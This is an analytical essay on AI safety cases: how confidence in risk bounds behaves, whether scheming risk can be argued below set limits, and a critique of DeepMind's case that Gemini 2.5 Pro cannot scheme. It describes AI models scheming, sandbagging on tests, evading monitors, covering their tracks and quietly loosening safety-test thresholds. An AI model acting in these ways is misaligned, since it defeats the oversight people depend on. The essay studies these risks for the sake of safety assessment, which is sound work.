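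Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether assessors who use the same method reach similar figures, and whether systems with higher confidence scores have fewer accidents. The second check is difficult even in established industries, because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential. Barrett and colleagues have begun work on the first check. They had language models play a panel of experts who estimate the probability that each defeater is real, and ran the process ten times to see how much the answers varied. Consistent answers would make the estimates easier for outsiders to reproduce, but they wouldn't show that the estimates were right, since, as Graydon and Holloway observe, a method that always reports medium confidence is also repeatable.

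## Does a weaker safety claim earn more confidence?

Barrett and colleagues describe two strategies for writing the top-level claim. A developer can make a very strong claim, such as that the system poses no cyber risk at all, and accept that the argument may deserve less confidence. Or it can claim that the probability that cyber misuse causes more than a stated number of deaths or dollars of damage is at most some percentage, and perhaps argue for this weaker claim with more confidence. They leave a worked comparison of the two strategies to future research.

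A weaker safety claim deserves at least as much confidence as a stricter one, provided that the harm, the period and the evidence stay the same. A risk below 1 in 1,000 is also below 1 in 100, so anyone who believes the stricter claim must believe the weaker one at least as strongly. The useful question is how fast confidence rises as a developer loosens the bound, if it rises at all.

This logic applies only when one claim implies the other. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests a marginal claim when nobody can quantify absolute safety, such as that a system is at least as safe as its previous version on relevant misuse tests. That claim may be easier to support than a bound on risk, but it doesn't imply one, because the previous version may have been dangerous.

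### How fast confidence rises

Bishop and colleagues point out that if an expert could state their confidence in every possible bound on the risk, the answers would describe everything the expert believes about it. Plotting confidence against the bound gives a curve, and choosing between a strong and a weak claim means choosing a point on this curve.

Two made-up examples show how much the shape of the curve matters. In the smooth example, the assessor thinks the risk is about 1 in 1,000 but could easily be ten times higher or lower. This belief is a lognormal distribution with its median at 1 in 1,000 and a standard deviation of a factor of ten. In the two-peaked example, the assessor thinks there is a 90% chance the risk is 1 in a million and a 10% chance it is 30%.

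| Bound on the risk | Confidence, smooth example | Confidence, two-peaked example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 84% | 90% |
| 1 in 20 | 95.5% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 98% | 90% |
| 30% | 99% | 100% |

In the smooth example, loosening the bound from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 adds 34 percentage points of confidence, and loosening it further to 1 in 10 adds another 14. In the two-peaked example, loosening the bound from 1 in a million to 29% adds no confidence.

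Confidence can rise faster than in the smooth example if the assessor is less uncertain. Bloomfield and colleagues modelled an assessor who was 67% sure that a system failed less than once in 100 demands, and 99.9% sure that it failed less than once in 10. The standard deviation of that belief was only a factor of about 2.5, so loosening the bound tenfold removed nearly all the doubt.

The shape of the curve depends on what the assessor is unsure about. Doubt about a quantity, such as how many criminals will try to misuse a model or how often a filter misses a harmful request, tends to give a smooth curve. Doubt about whether a crucial assumption is true, such as the assumption that a model isn't scheming, can give two peaks. Many safety cases probably contain both kinds of doubt, so the curve would climb for a while and then level off below 100%.

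Once the curve is flat, the developer needs evidence that distinguishes the harmless possibility from the dangerous one. Suppose a harmless system would always pass a certain test and a dangerous one would pass it 20% of the time. In the two-peaked example, a pass would reduce the chance that the system is dangerous from 10% to about 2.2%. Confidence would rise to about 97.8% at every bound from 1 in a million up to 30%, whereas loosening the bound within that range would leave confidence unchanged.

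### Limits on expected risk and limits with required confidence

A regulator who wants to keep risk below 5% could write the rule in at least two ways. It could limit the expected risk, or it could require 95% confidence that the risk is below 5%. The same system can pass one rule and fail the other.

| Rule | Smooth example | Two-peaked example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected risk below 5% | Met (1.4%) | Met (3%) |
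| Expected risk below 1% | Not met (1.4%) | Not met (3%) |
| 95% confidence that risk is below 5% | Met (95.5%) | Not met (90%) |
| 95% confidence that risk is below 1% | Not met (84%) | Not met (90%) |

In the two-peaked example, the expected risk is 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3%, nearly all of it from the dangerous possibility. The system meets a 5% limit on expected risk, but it fails a rule that requires 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit, whether that limit is 5% or 1%.

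In the smooth example, the expected risk is far above the median of 1 in 1,000. For a lognormal belief,

expected risk = median × e^(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the risk. A factor of ten makes σ about 2.3, so the expected risk is about 14 times the median, or 1.4%. About nine-tenths of it comes from the roughly one-in-six chance that the true risk is above 1 in 100.

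The required level of confidence matters as much as the bound. If the regulator asked for only 90% confidence that the risk is below 1%, the two-peaked system would pass and the smooth one would fail, even though the two-peaked system has about twice the expected risk. A confidence rule also doesn't measure how far the risk could exceed the bound. If the dangerous possibility meant certain catastrophe instead of a 30% risk, the expected risk would rise from 3% to 10%, but confidence that the risk is below 5% would still be 90%.

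The two measures are related, because the expected risk is the area above the confidence curve when both axes run from 0 to 1:

expected risk = ∫₀¹ (1 − confidence that the risk is below b) db.

A confidence rule uses only one point on the curve, while a limit on expected risk depends on the whole curve. A low expected risk guarantees some confidence because, by Markov's inequality, the chance that the risk is b or higher can't exceed the expected risk divided by b. An expected risk of 0.25% guarantees at least 95% confidence that the risk is below 5%, but an expected risk of 3% guarantees only 40%. Conversely, 95% confidence in a 1% bound still allows an expected risk of almost 6%. This worst case is x + y − xy, where x is the 5% doubt and y is the 1% bound.

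Expected risk seems the better main rule for a single decision about whether to run a chance of catastrophe. A 3% chance of disaster is about equally bad for the people at risk whether it comes from the system's randomness or from the assessor's ignorance. Decision-makers can also weigh an expected risk against benefits, or add it to the expected risks of other systems. Bishop and colleagues treat it as the figure an expert might pass to the safety case for a wider system, such as a whole plant.

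The average risk is less suitable for repeated exposure. Suppose the two-peaked system runs for 20 years and the percentages are annual risks. Treating each year as an independent 3% risk gives a 46% chance of at least one catastrophe. The correct figure is about 10%, because a system that is nearly harmless in the first year stays nearly harmless, and one with an annual risk of 30% will almost certainly cause a catastrophe within 20 years. The assessor has to calculate the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for all 20 years under each possibility, then average the results.

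A confidence rule requires less information than a limit on expected risk. An assessor may have good reasons to be 95% sure of a bound but no sensible estimate of the risk if the bound fails. A confidence rule also makes it harder to pass by adjusting that estimate. Under a 1% limit on expected risk, the developer of the two-peaked system could pass by arguing that the dangerous possibility carries a 9% risk instead of 30%. That argument wouldn't help under the confidence rule, because 9% is still over the limit. A regulator worried about optimistic guesses could therefore limit the expected risk and also require a minimum level of confidence.

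IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, uses elements of both rules. For equipment that acts only on demand, it defines its levels by the average probability of failure, and Bloomfield and colleagues note that this means averaging over the assessor's uncertainty. For data on hardware failures, it requires 70% confidence. In Bloomfield and colleagues' model, 70% confidence that a system belongs in one band leaves the average failure rate close to the edge of the next, looser band. A developer who met the confidence requirement could therefore have almost no margin on the average.

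### Choosing which claim to argue for

Safety assessors already loosen claims to gain confidence. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, assessors whose evidence points to safety integrity level 2 may rate the system at level 1 because of their doubts. For equipment that acts on demand, level 2 means between 1 and 10 failures in 1,000 demands, and level 1 allows ten times as many. If the case relies mainly on expert judgement and on having followed the standard's practices, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest lowering the claim by two levels, which allows a hundred times as many failures.

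Their model supports this habit, but it assumes that belief is spread smoothly over possible failure rates. If the main worry is that engineers misunderstood what the system has to do, the failure rate could be high enough to make even the looser claim false. An assessor should ask what mistake would make the looser claim false. If the same mistake would defeat the strict claim, loosening the bound adds little confidence.

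Writing a probability into the top-level claim can also improve the argument. Barrett and colleagues report that when the aim is a strongly argued figure for the system's risk, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this to estimating confidence in the argument separately. The developer can then look for changes to the argument or the system that would bring the risk below the stated probability.

A number in the claim can make the supporting claims more realistic too. "Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day" is false if monitoring misses one, so a developer would find it easier to support "monitoring detects at least eight in ten new kinds of attack within a day". But the safety case then has to include the risk from the two in ten that monitoring may miss, so some of the doubt about the argument becomes part of the stated risk.

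Looser claims also need fewer tests. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, studied self-driving cars, using the conservative method that assumes the worst belief the assessor can't rule out. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses and can't say more. Before any tests, this guarantees 90% confidence in each of the claims below. Applying their theorem gives the number of tests without a failure that would raise it to 95%:

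| Claim to support | Tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Fails less than once in 5,000 uses | about 7,500 |
| Fails less than once in 1,000 uses | about 830 |
| Fails less than once in 100 uses | about 75 |

In this case, loosening the claim adds no guaranteed confidence at first but makes each test more informative, because a system that fails once in 100 uses is much easier to catch than one that fails once in 5,000. For any claim stricter than once in 10,000, the method guarantees no confidence, however many tests the system passes, because the assessor's starting belief doesn't rule out a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000.

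The assessor also has to decide which measure to be cautious about, because the belief that gives the lowest confidence in a bound can greatly understate the expected risk. Suppose the same assessor has seen ten clean tests and the claimed bound is 1 in 1,000. Confidence in that bound is lowest when the 10% doubt is placed just above 1 in 1,000, where the tests are least likely to rule it out. The chance of failure on the next use then appears to be about 1 in 5,300. Placing the doubt where it makes that chance as high as possible gives about 1 in 260. Salako and Muhammad likewise warn that whether a starting belief is conservative depends on the claim being made.

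### When a looser bound is only a step

A developer sometimes argues for a looser bound first, hoping to justify a stricter one later. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that a regulator might give a system a provisional rating while uncertainty is high and improve the rating after a period of operation. They compare this with organisations that first use off-the-shelf software only where safety doesn't depend on it. The risk analysis would have to include the greater risk during the provisional period.

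At Sizewell B, regulators accepted the looser claim of 1 failure in 1,000 demands based on the development process and extensive analysis of the software. The most direct evidence for that claim came some time after licensing, when testing under realistic operating conditions supported the figure with high confidence. The testing did not establish the original claim of 1 in 10,000.

Failure-free operation supports a stricter claim only if the assessor already has some reason to think the stricter claim might be true. The assessor in Bishop and colleagues' example, who is 99% confident of at most one failure in 2,000 demands, can never justify a lower failure rate through failure-free tests alone. If the assessor also thinks there is a 50% chance that the system has no faults, 1,000 failure-free tests reduce the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand to about 1 in 5,300. If the assessor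 puts the chance of no faults at 90%, the worst-case figure after the same tests is about 1 in 31,000.

Bishop and colleagues think an expert could more comfortably defend a belief that a simple, formally checked system is perfect than a belief that a complex one fails extremely rarely. A large language model is too complex for the argument from perfection, so its developer would need some other reason to expect a very low risk.

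A provisional period is also a poor way to resolve a two-peaked doubt about catastrophe. If the risks in the example above are annual, running the system for a year carries a 3% chance of catastrophe. A year without one lowers the chance that the system is dangerous only from 10% to about 7%. The harmless test described earlier would have lowered it to 2.2%.

### Do invented curves give false precision?

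Nobody measured the curves in the two examples, and a real assessor would have trouble drawing one. Zhao and colleagues object that people who force themselves to state a complete distribution add assumptions they can't justify. When tests show few or no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on those assumptions. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews about confidence in safety cases in which 13 of 19 practitioners had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

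The curve in the smooth example gives a 0.1% chance to risks above 100%, which are impossible. Treating these as 100% lowers the expected risk from 1.4% to 1.2%. With the same correction and the same median of 1 in 1,000, the expected risk is 0.4% if the standard deviation is a factor of five and 3.2% if it is a factor of twenty. A 1% limit would therefore be met with a factor of five but exceeded with the example's factor of ten, which the assessor may have chosen because it is a round number.

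Bloomfield and Rushby answer that numbers can sharpen a decision if people use them carefully, and that words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently, which contributed to the failure. They also cite a case where numbers misled people. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty, although engineers had serious concerns about how the space shuttle's seals would behave in the cold.

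A better reason to use an invented curve is that it can show which uncertainty affects the expected risk most, even when nobody should trust the total. In the two-peaked example, making the harmless possibility a hundred times riskier, at 1 in 10,000, raises the expected risk only from 3.00% to 3.01%, while halving the chance that the system is dangerous cuts it to 1.5%. Further work on the harmless possibility's risk would therefore be wasted, even if the 10% should have been 5% or 20%. In the smooth example, evidence about how high the risk could plausibly be is more useful than a better estimate of the median, which would leave most of the uncertainty about expected risk in place.

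## Can misalignment risk be argued below 0.25%, 1% or 5%?

The researcher who proposed the 0.25% budget doubts that AI companies could show they were keeping to it. The argument, from January 2025, concerns AI systems that outperform top human experts at virtually every task a person can do remotely on a computer. If companies build and use the first such systems within four years, the researcher sees a less than 20% chance that they make a successful safety case. The 0.25% limit also covers any earlier model powerful enough to be dangerous, so a company couldn't take a large risk with one model in order to use it to help make the next one safe.

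### Why the strictest limit looks out of reach

A safety case for such a system would have to address theft, misalignment, and people (especially company insiders) using the system to seize power. Theft by a hostile state wouldn't be an existential catastrophe in itself, but it could make one considerably more likely. The researcher thinks the company would very likely need security that withstands the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, which RAND, an American research organisation, calls security level 5. No company seems likely to reach that level within four years, particularly without severely reducing its productivity. Weaker security might be enough if stealing the model would save a thief little time or money compared with training its own.

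Misalignment is hard to rule out because a scheming model would try to look safe. One researcher considers scheming reasonably likely before seeing any evidence and doubts that current kinds of test could show whether a model is scheming. Other well-regarded safety experts might think scheming two to four times less likely, but the researcher doesn't expect them to rule it out confidently either. Even if a model has an 80% chance of being harmless, the company may have no way to tell whether it is. The company also has to convince an auditor, which is harder than gathering enough evidence to persuade an expert who studies all of it at length.

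In the most optimistic outcome the researcher describes, the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models all provide evidence against scheming, and the chance of it might fall to about 3%. The researcher thinks this outcome is perhaps 15% likely. Lowering the chance of scheming from 3% to 0.25% would take further evidence that favours safety by about 13 to 1.

A company can't count on the optimistic outcome. If it estimates a 20% chance of scheming, and there is a 15% chance that new evidence will lower that estimate to 3%, the estimate must average about 23% in the other cases. This is because a company that expected the evidence to lower its estimate on average should already have lowered it.

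Further evidence could come from monitoring and restrictions that stop a scheming model from doing serious harm. Reverse-engineering the model into algorithms that people understand could also provide evidence, but the researcher considers this very unlikely within four years. Simpler ways of reading a model's internal activity might work, but it would be hard to know whether they did, because realistic schemers to test them on are hard to build.

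AI systems could also speed up the safety research. The researcher optimistically assumes that a company gets one year with AI that makes research three times as fast and another with AI that makes it ten times as fast, then loses half of the gain to delays and other problems. That leaves (2 + 9) ÷ 2, or 5.5, extra years of research. But most of those years come from the faster AI, which might scheme and sabotage the work. The company would need a safety case for that AI too, and the researcher doubts that its chance of scheming would be as low as a quarter of the final system's.

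### How much evidence a looser limit saves

The researcher works out only the step from 3% to 0.25%, but the same method gives the evidence needed for other limits. Suppose for now that scheming always ends in an existential catastrophe and that nothing else causes one. If the chance of scheming is s and the limit is t,

factor needed = [s ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ [t ÷ (1 − t)].

A factor of 12 means that a harmless model must be 12 times as likely as a scheming one to produce the evidence.

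| Chance of scheming so far | Factor needed for 0.25% | For 1% | For 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12 | 3 | none |
| 15% | 70 | 17 | 3 |
| 20% | 100 | 25 | 5 |
| 25% | 133 | 33 | 6 |

Starting from 20%, a company could meet the 5% limit with one test that harmless models always pass and schemers pass one time in five. To meet the 0.25% limit, it would need a test that schemers pass only one time in a hundred. Three tests like the first would reduce the odds of scheming by a factor of 125 if they were independent. But a model able to see through one test would probably see through the others, so the combined factor might be little more than 5.

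A looser limit can also make the verdict depend less on the reviewer's starting belief. Suppose a company has evidence that divides the odds of misalignment by 20. A reviewer who began at 5% would end at about 0.26%, while one who began at 25% would end at about 1.6%. Both would accept a claim that the risk is below 5%, but they would disagree about whether it is below 1%, and neither would accept that it is below 0.25%. This is an advantage because the researcher expects estimates of scheming to remain highly sensitive to people's starting beliefs.

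The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because scheming need not end in catastrophe. Staff might catch the model, or its plan might fail. If only half of scheming models caused a catastrophe, a 10% chance of scheming would meet the 5% limit. For a starting 20% chance of scheming, the factors needed would fall to about 50 for the 0.25% limit, 12 for 1% and 2 for 5%.

It is too optimistic in another respect, because other dangers use up part of the limit. Suppose, for illustration, that theft of the model by a hostile state would add 10 percentage points to the existential risk. Even if the model certainly wasn't scheming, the company could then tolerate at most a 2.5% chance of theft under the 0.25% limit, a 10% chance under the 1% limit and a 50% chance under the 5% limit.

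The researcher thinks a safety case for 5% is more viable than one for 0.25% but would probably still need level 5 security. With the illustrative figure for theft, level 5 security would be needed only if weaker security made theft more likely than not, or if scheming and other dangers already accounted for much of the 5%. The judgement may be right, but it is harder to check than the argument about scheming because the researcher gives no figures for the probability of theft or the risk it would add.

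AI can also cause disaster without scheming, by being careless or by lacking the judgement for work that people can't check. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which discusses handing safety research and strategy over to AI systems, suggests that on the default path somewhat more of the risk comes from these shortcomings than from scheming. If a developer has months to spare and works hard to reduce the risk, most of the remaining risk probably comes from scheming. The table therefore fits a careful developer better than a careless one.

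### How likely is scheming to begin with?

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* lowers an estimate of the probability of scheming from about 25% to about 15%. The estimate is for the first AI systems able to speed up safety research tenfold, and it already accounts for the countermeasures developers might use. The essay's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The model has extensive knowledge of how developers train AI, has ample room to plan, and sometimes exploits flaws in its training tasks. Yet its reasoning in ordinary training contained no traces of scheming, even in a version not trained to keep its reasoning harmless.

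One proposed explanation is that the model learned to reason mainly from human writing, in which people working hard on a maths problem are seldom secretly plotting. Later training with rewards mostly taught it better ways to solve problems, and a few megabytes of examples can reproduce the effect of that training. The same network produces both short answers and long reasoning, so good behaviour in one should tend to carry over to the other.

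These are plausible reasons for a lower estimate, but the change is small compared with what a strict safety case needs. Going from 25% to 15% cuts the odds by a factor of about 1.9. A company starting from 15% would still need to cut them by a factor of about 70 to reach 0.25%. The essay calls 15% high, supports a ban on developing superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than people), and says the argument changes little for AI of that kind.

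A commenter offered a counterexample: an experimental model that reasoned at length about how its training would reward it. This became more common during training, and the model's reasoning became harder to read. The essay's author replied that the examples came from test environments designed to tempt the model into breaking rules, and narrowed the claim to ordinary training. A model that thinks about its graders isn't necessarily scheming, since it may have no goal beyond a good score. But it has an ability a schemer would need, and its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

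Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and finds more scheming in the more capable ones. In one setting, Apollo Research gave the model a goal, such as spreading renewable energy, and told it that nothing else mattered. Those results show what a model can do under strong pressure more than what it would do unprompted. Apollo Research also finds it hard to draw clear practical recommendations from its tests. The results still affect the argument for low risk, because a more capable schemer would pass more tests, which makes each pass less informative.

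Reading a model's internal activity might help when the model can recognise tests. In 2024 Anthropic sketched a safety case built on this idea. Developers would look for patterns of activity associated with deception or harmful plans, and for patterns associated with treating a statement as true. They would run the same test twice, telling the model once that it was being tested and once that it was talking to a real person with nobody monitoring. Each time, they would adjust the "truth" patterns so that the model behaved as if it believed what it was told. If it performed better or misbehaved only when it believed nobody was monitoring, its ordinary test results would be misleading.

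In the sketch, the developers test their methods on three models they deliberately made misaligned. The results are hypothetical. Anthropic thinks none of its sketches fully addresses the risk of sabotage, and it attaches no probabilities to them.

Suppose the method catches all three misaligned models. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to a developer's track record, it has roughly a 4 in 5 chance of catching the next one. A clean result is then at most five times as likely from a model that isn't scheming as from one that is, which at best lowers a 20% chance of scheming to just under 5%. Reaching 1% would take 23 misaligned models caught without a miss, and 0.25% would take 98. Even these estimates are optimistic, because they assume that a model that started scheming without anyone intending it would resemble the ones that researchers built.

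### Passing trust along a chain of AI systems

Another AI safety researcher thinks it is possible to be more than 90% confident that superintelligence is safe, and perhaps more than 95% if developers have a couple of years for careful research. The argument starts with an AI system that developers trust with a certain range of tasks because it behaved well on similar ones and they don't think it was deceiving them during tests. One of its tasks is to build a more capable successor and check that it is safe. The successor does the same, and so on until the chain reaches superintelligence. People don't have to understand directly why the last system is safe, provided that the first was trustworthy and each one judged its successor correctly.

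This researcher still doesn't expect companies to provide high assurance against extinction-level dangers from such AI within the next five years. Scientists agree little on how to show that it is safe, and they can't learn by trial and error with systems capable of taking over. If a wrong safety argument would mean catastrophe, 95% confidence in the argument is only just enough for a 5% limit and far too little for 1%. The optimistic researcher therefore disagrees with the pessimistic one mainly about the looser limits, and offers little reason to think a company could soon show that the risk is below 0.25%.

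*How might we safely pass the buck to AI* defends a similar approach, and commenters on it discuss where such a chain could fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, asks how people who can't tell good safety arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. If they reward the arguments they find convincing, the AI may learn to exploit their mistakes.

The reply is to proceed in small steps. An AI that imitates a top researcher working for three months would create one that imitates six months of work, which would create one that imitates a year, and so on up to decades. Because each step is small, if a new system suddenly behaved worse, it had probably been faking good behaviour. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could train an AI to imitate him successfully without it becoming dangerous. The chain's defender concedes that this might happen by default and thinks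 preventing it is most of the work left for humans.

If the first system has a 3% chance of scheming, later systems can't remove that doubt by vouching for one another, because a scheming system could vouch for a scheming successor. Each hand-over may also add more doubt. If the risks are independent, keeping the total risk across ten hand-overs to 5% requires about 99.5% confidence in each one, and keeping it to 0.25% requires about 99.975%. The defender answers that trustworthy systems would watch for errors and correct them before they accumulate. This might work for honest mistakes, but it wouldn't help if the first system was scheming.

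An advantage of the chain is that people would have to establish trust directly only in the first system. Redwood Research likewise recommends handing work over to AI that is only slightly more capable than the job requires, since weaker AI is less likely to scheme and is easier to oversee. It tentatively estimates a more than 90% chance that the AI systems then manage the risks successfully, given a good start and about a month's lead over competitors. But it says that most of the difficulty in reaching even 95% assurance lies in ruling out scheming at the start, and that developers are unlikely to have good grounds for being very confident. A 90% chance of success after a good start and a 97% chance that the first systems aren't scheming would give about 87% overall. The developer itself wouldn't create all of the remaining 13% risk, because some failures would come from outside dangers,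 such as other companies' AI.

The commenters also disagree about what a developer should do after detecting a scheming model. Training the model to stop having scheming thoughts may only teach it to hide them. One commenter would discard the model and train another by a different method, using the detector only to accept or reject the result. Suppose 20% of models scheme and the detector catches four in five of them, with no false alarms. A model that passes then has about a 5% chance of scheming. If training against the detector taught schemers to evade it, so that it caught only one in five, that chance would rise to about 17%.

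Discarding models therefore looks better, but each rejection suggests that the developer's methods often produce schemers, so 20% may soon look too low as a starting estimate. Another commenter adds that a developer usually won't be able to tell whether it has made real progress or just trained away the warning signs.

### Dangers that nobody has listed

A company could have good evidence about scheming and theft and still miss a danger that nobody had thought of. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that AI companies make too little allowance for such dangers. They published the essay through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about advanced AI, but the views in it are only their own. They reviewed the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in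 versions dated from December 2023 to March 2025.

None of the five policies stated how much residual risk the company would accept or set out a process for estimating probabilities. They also made too little allowance for tests missing a dangerous ability, since a test can only show the minimum that a model can do.

Collman and colleagues give persuasion as an example. Anthropic wrote in its policy that it did not yet understand the danger of highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments. The policy also called for a compelling case that no unexamined threat posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues would accept leaving persuasion out given a well-supported claim that its risk was below some percentage, but not because it is poorly understood, since a danger that nobody understands could be large.

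Collman and colleagues want companies to publish an estimate of the total risk, including unknown dangers, together with the reliability of their safeguards, the error rates of their tests and the residual risk they accept. Critics would dispute the numbers, but Collman and colleagues consider that largely the point of publishing them. Publishing them seems right even if they are guesses, because a reviewer who sees that a company started from a 5% chance of scheming can ask what happens at 25%. The reviewer couldn't test the company's reasoning this way if it said only that the risk was acceptable.

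An allowance for unknown dangers would make strict limits harder to meet. If a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the company has missed a catastrophic danger, evidence about scheming and theft alone can't bring the total risk below 1%, let alone 0.25%. A 5% limit would leave four percentage points for all other dangers combined. Collman and colleagues would not consider a 5% risk safe, because their standard for superintelligence is to prevent every such catastrophe, everywhere and indefinitely. They think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, so by their estimate such a project would exceed all three limits.

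## What risk levels do current AI safety cases claim, and do they support them?

None of the main rules for frontier AI sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Developers have to set their own limit, and they mostly describe it in words rather than numbers.

### What the rules require

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to set their own thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more detailed requirements for the procedure. Companies that sign it must write down and justify their criteria for accepting a risk, normally as measurable tiers of model capability, and must allow a safety margin. They may add estimates of risk,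 but the code sets no maximum for those estimates.

California's SB 53 covers "foreseeable and material" risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) attributes the same figures to New York's RAISE Act. These figures specify the size of the harm but not its probability, so two people could agree that a model might cause a billion-dollar incident and still disagree about whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of it is "material".

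General standards on risk management don't supply the missing probability either. Ziosi and colleagues describe a technique called risk-bearing capacity, which estimates how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or goals. This is a poor guide to catastrophes, because a company's losses are limited to what it owns and the harm to other people could be far greater. They also report that policies from Meta and Anthropic in 2025 referred to benefits as well as risks. If a company may accept more risk for more benefit, an outsider can't tell from the policy alone what level of risk would make it stop.

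### DeepMind's claim that its model can't scheme well enough

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. Its top-level claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The abstract makes a weaker claim, that the model is "almost certainly incapable" of such harm. Neither claim includes a number, and "almost certainly" could mean a 1% chance of being wrong or a 0.01% chance, which is 100 times smaller.

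DeepMind first claims that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth as good as the best humans' and at least basic situational awareness, meaning it knows what it is, how people are using it and how they are watching it. DeepMind then claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it performed poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model has to do something forbidden and remove the traces, and in another it has to get prohibited content past an automated monitor.

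If a model needs both abilities, showing that it lacks either one is enough, so the argument can survive a mistake in one set of tests. If each set leaves a 10% chance that the model has the ability being tested, and those chances are independent, the chance that it has both is 1%. But a model might deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. That would make both sets unreliable at once, and the chance that the model has both abilities could then be as high as 10%. DeepMind lists sandbagging among the weaknesses of its case and gives no argument that rules it out.

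The case doesn't define "severe harm". In another paper from 2025, DeepMind describes severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity". Human extinction would count, but a fatal car crash would not, because such crashes happen regularly. DeepMind leaves everything in between for society to decide. A developer can still specify which harms its evidence covers, even if society should probably decide how much harm is acceptable.

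The external reviewers had to write their own definition before they could continue. They chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. An accident that killed 60 people would not meet this definition, but it would meet the threshold in the Californian law.

The reviewers also couldn't tell where the model would be used. "Internal deployment" might mean within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs products used by billions of people. DeepMind expects the case to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months. During that time, its engineers will be trying to improve planning and awareness of context, because useful assistants need both. According to the case, these are among the abilities the model lacks.

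DeepMind may not have intended the case to justify deployment. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but the reviewers could not establish whether anyone used it to decide on deployment or it was a research exercise. They judged it as a case for deployment, which is the more demanding standard. They also called the argument unusually explicit and commended DeepMind for releasing the tests.

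### How the external review worked

Six people worked on the review for about one day a week over three months. They used Assurance 2.0, which review co-author Robin Bloomfield helped to develop. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group wouldn't settle too quickly on one person's view. They then modelled the system, listed ways it could cause harm, searched each branch of the argument for defeaters and weighed the evidence. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little involvement.

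The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counteract a developer's tendency to look for confirmation. They finished by writing three counter-cases, or arguments against the parts the safety case depends on most. They wrote one each on its use of test results, its reliance on human oversight, and its lack of evidence about how DeepMind develops and manages its systems.

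Some of the reviewers' complaints are about form. For example, the guidance they followed discourages arguments that need only one of two claims to be true, but breaking it doesn't make an argument wrong. The objections to DeepMind's two steps are more serious.

### Does severe harm require stealth?

The external review offers two accidents as counterexamples to the first step. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single change that nobody had to hide passed through ordinary controls and caused the damage.

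The CrowdStrike example is the stronger of the two, because Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion in the reviewers' own definition. Neither accident involved scheming, so DeepMind could answer that its argument concerns deliberate, covert harm, but its top-level claim doesn't contain that restriction. A model trying to cause a similar outage would also need only enough stealth to get one harmful change past a reviewer, which is less than the best human saboteurs have.

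DeepMind uses an analogy to argue that a model would need stealth. Companies have mostly managed to stop all but their most skilled employees from sabotaging them, so a model under comparable oversight would have to be just as skilled. The diagram of the argument lists "threat modelling and examples" as support for this claim, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph. They also doubt that oversight of AI would be comparable. Many copies of a model can work at once, faster than people can check them, and an employer has a financial reason to check less as trust grows.

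A model could also do harm in stages. While doing ordinary programming work, it might loosen the pass mark of a safety test by a few percentage points, and a more capable successor might later pass that test when it should have failed. Each change would be small enough to look like a normal mistake. The reviewers rate the plausibility of such routes as low to moderate but rising, because AI already writes and reviews important code.

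A model may not need situational awareness either, because people can give it the information and access that DeepMind assumes it would have to work out how to get. For example, an engineer might give it internal documents or an account with far too many permissions.

### How strongly do the tests support the second step?

The reviewers built a model of the deployed system with eleven components, including memory, tools, access controls and the people who approve changes. DeepMind mainly tests one of these, the language model. A model that seems unaware of its surroundings in a single session might learn a lot about them if its memory lasted for weeks.

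Many of the tests are also similar. In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model has to notice that it can't finish a task unless it changes a configuration file. The reviewers count only about three distinct tests among the eleven. Of the five stealth tests, they consider the ones on covering tracks and evading a monitor informative. Two others count weakly against DeepMind's claim. In a test of whether models could steer people towards bad decisions, the models succeeded without detection between 35% and 56% of the time.

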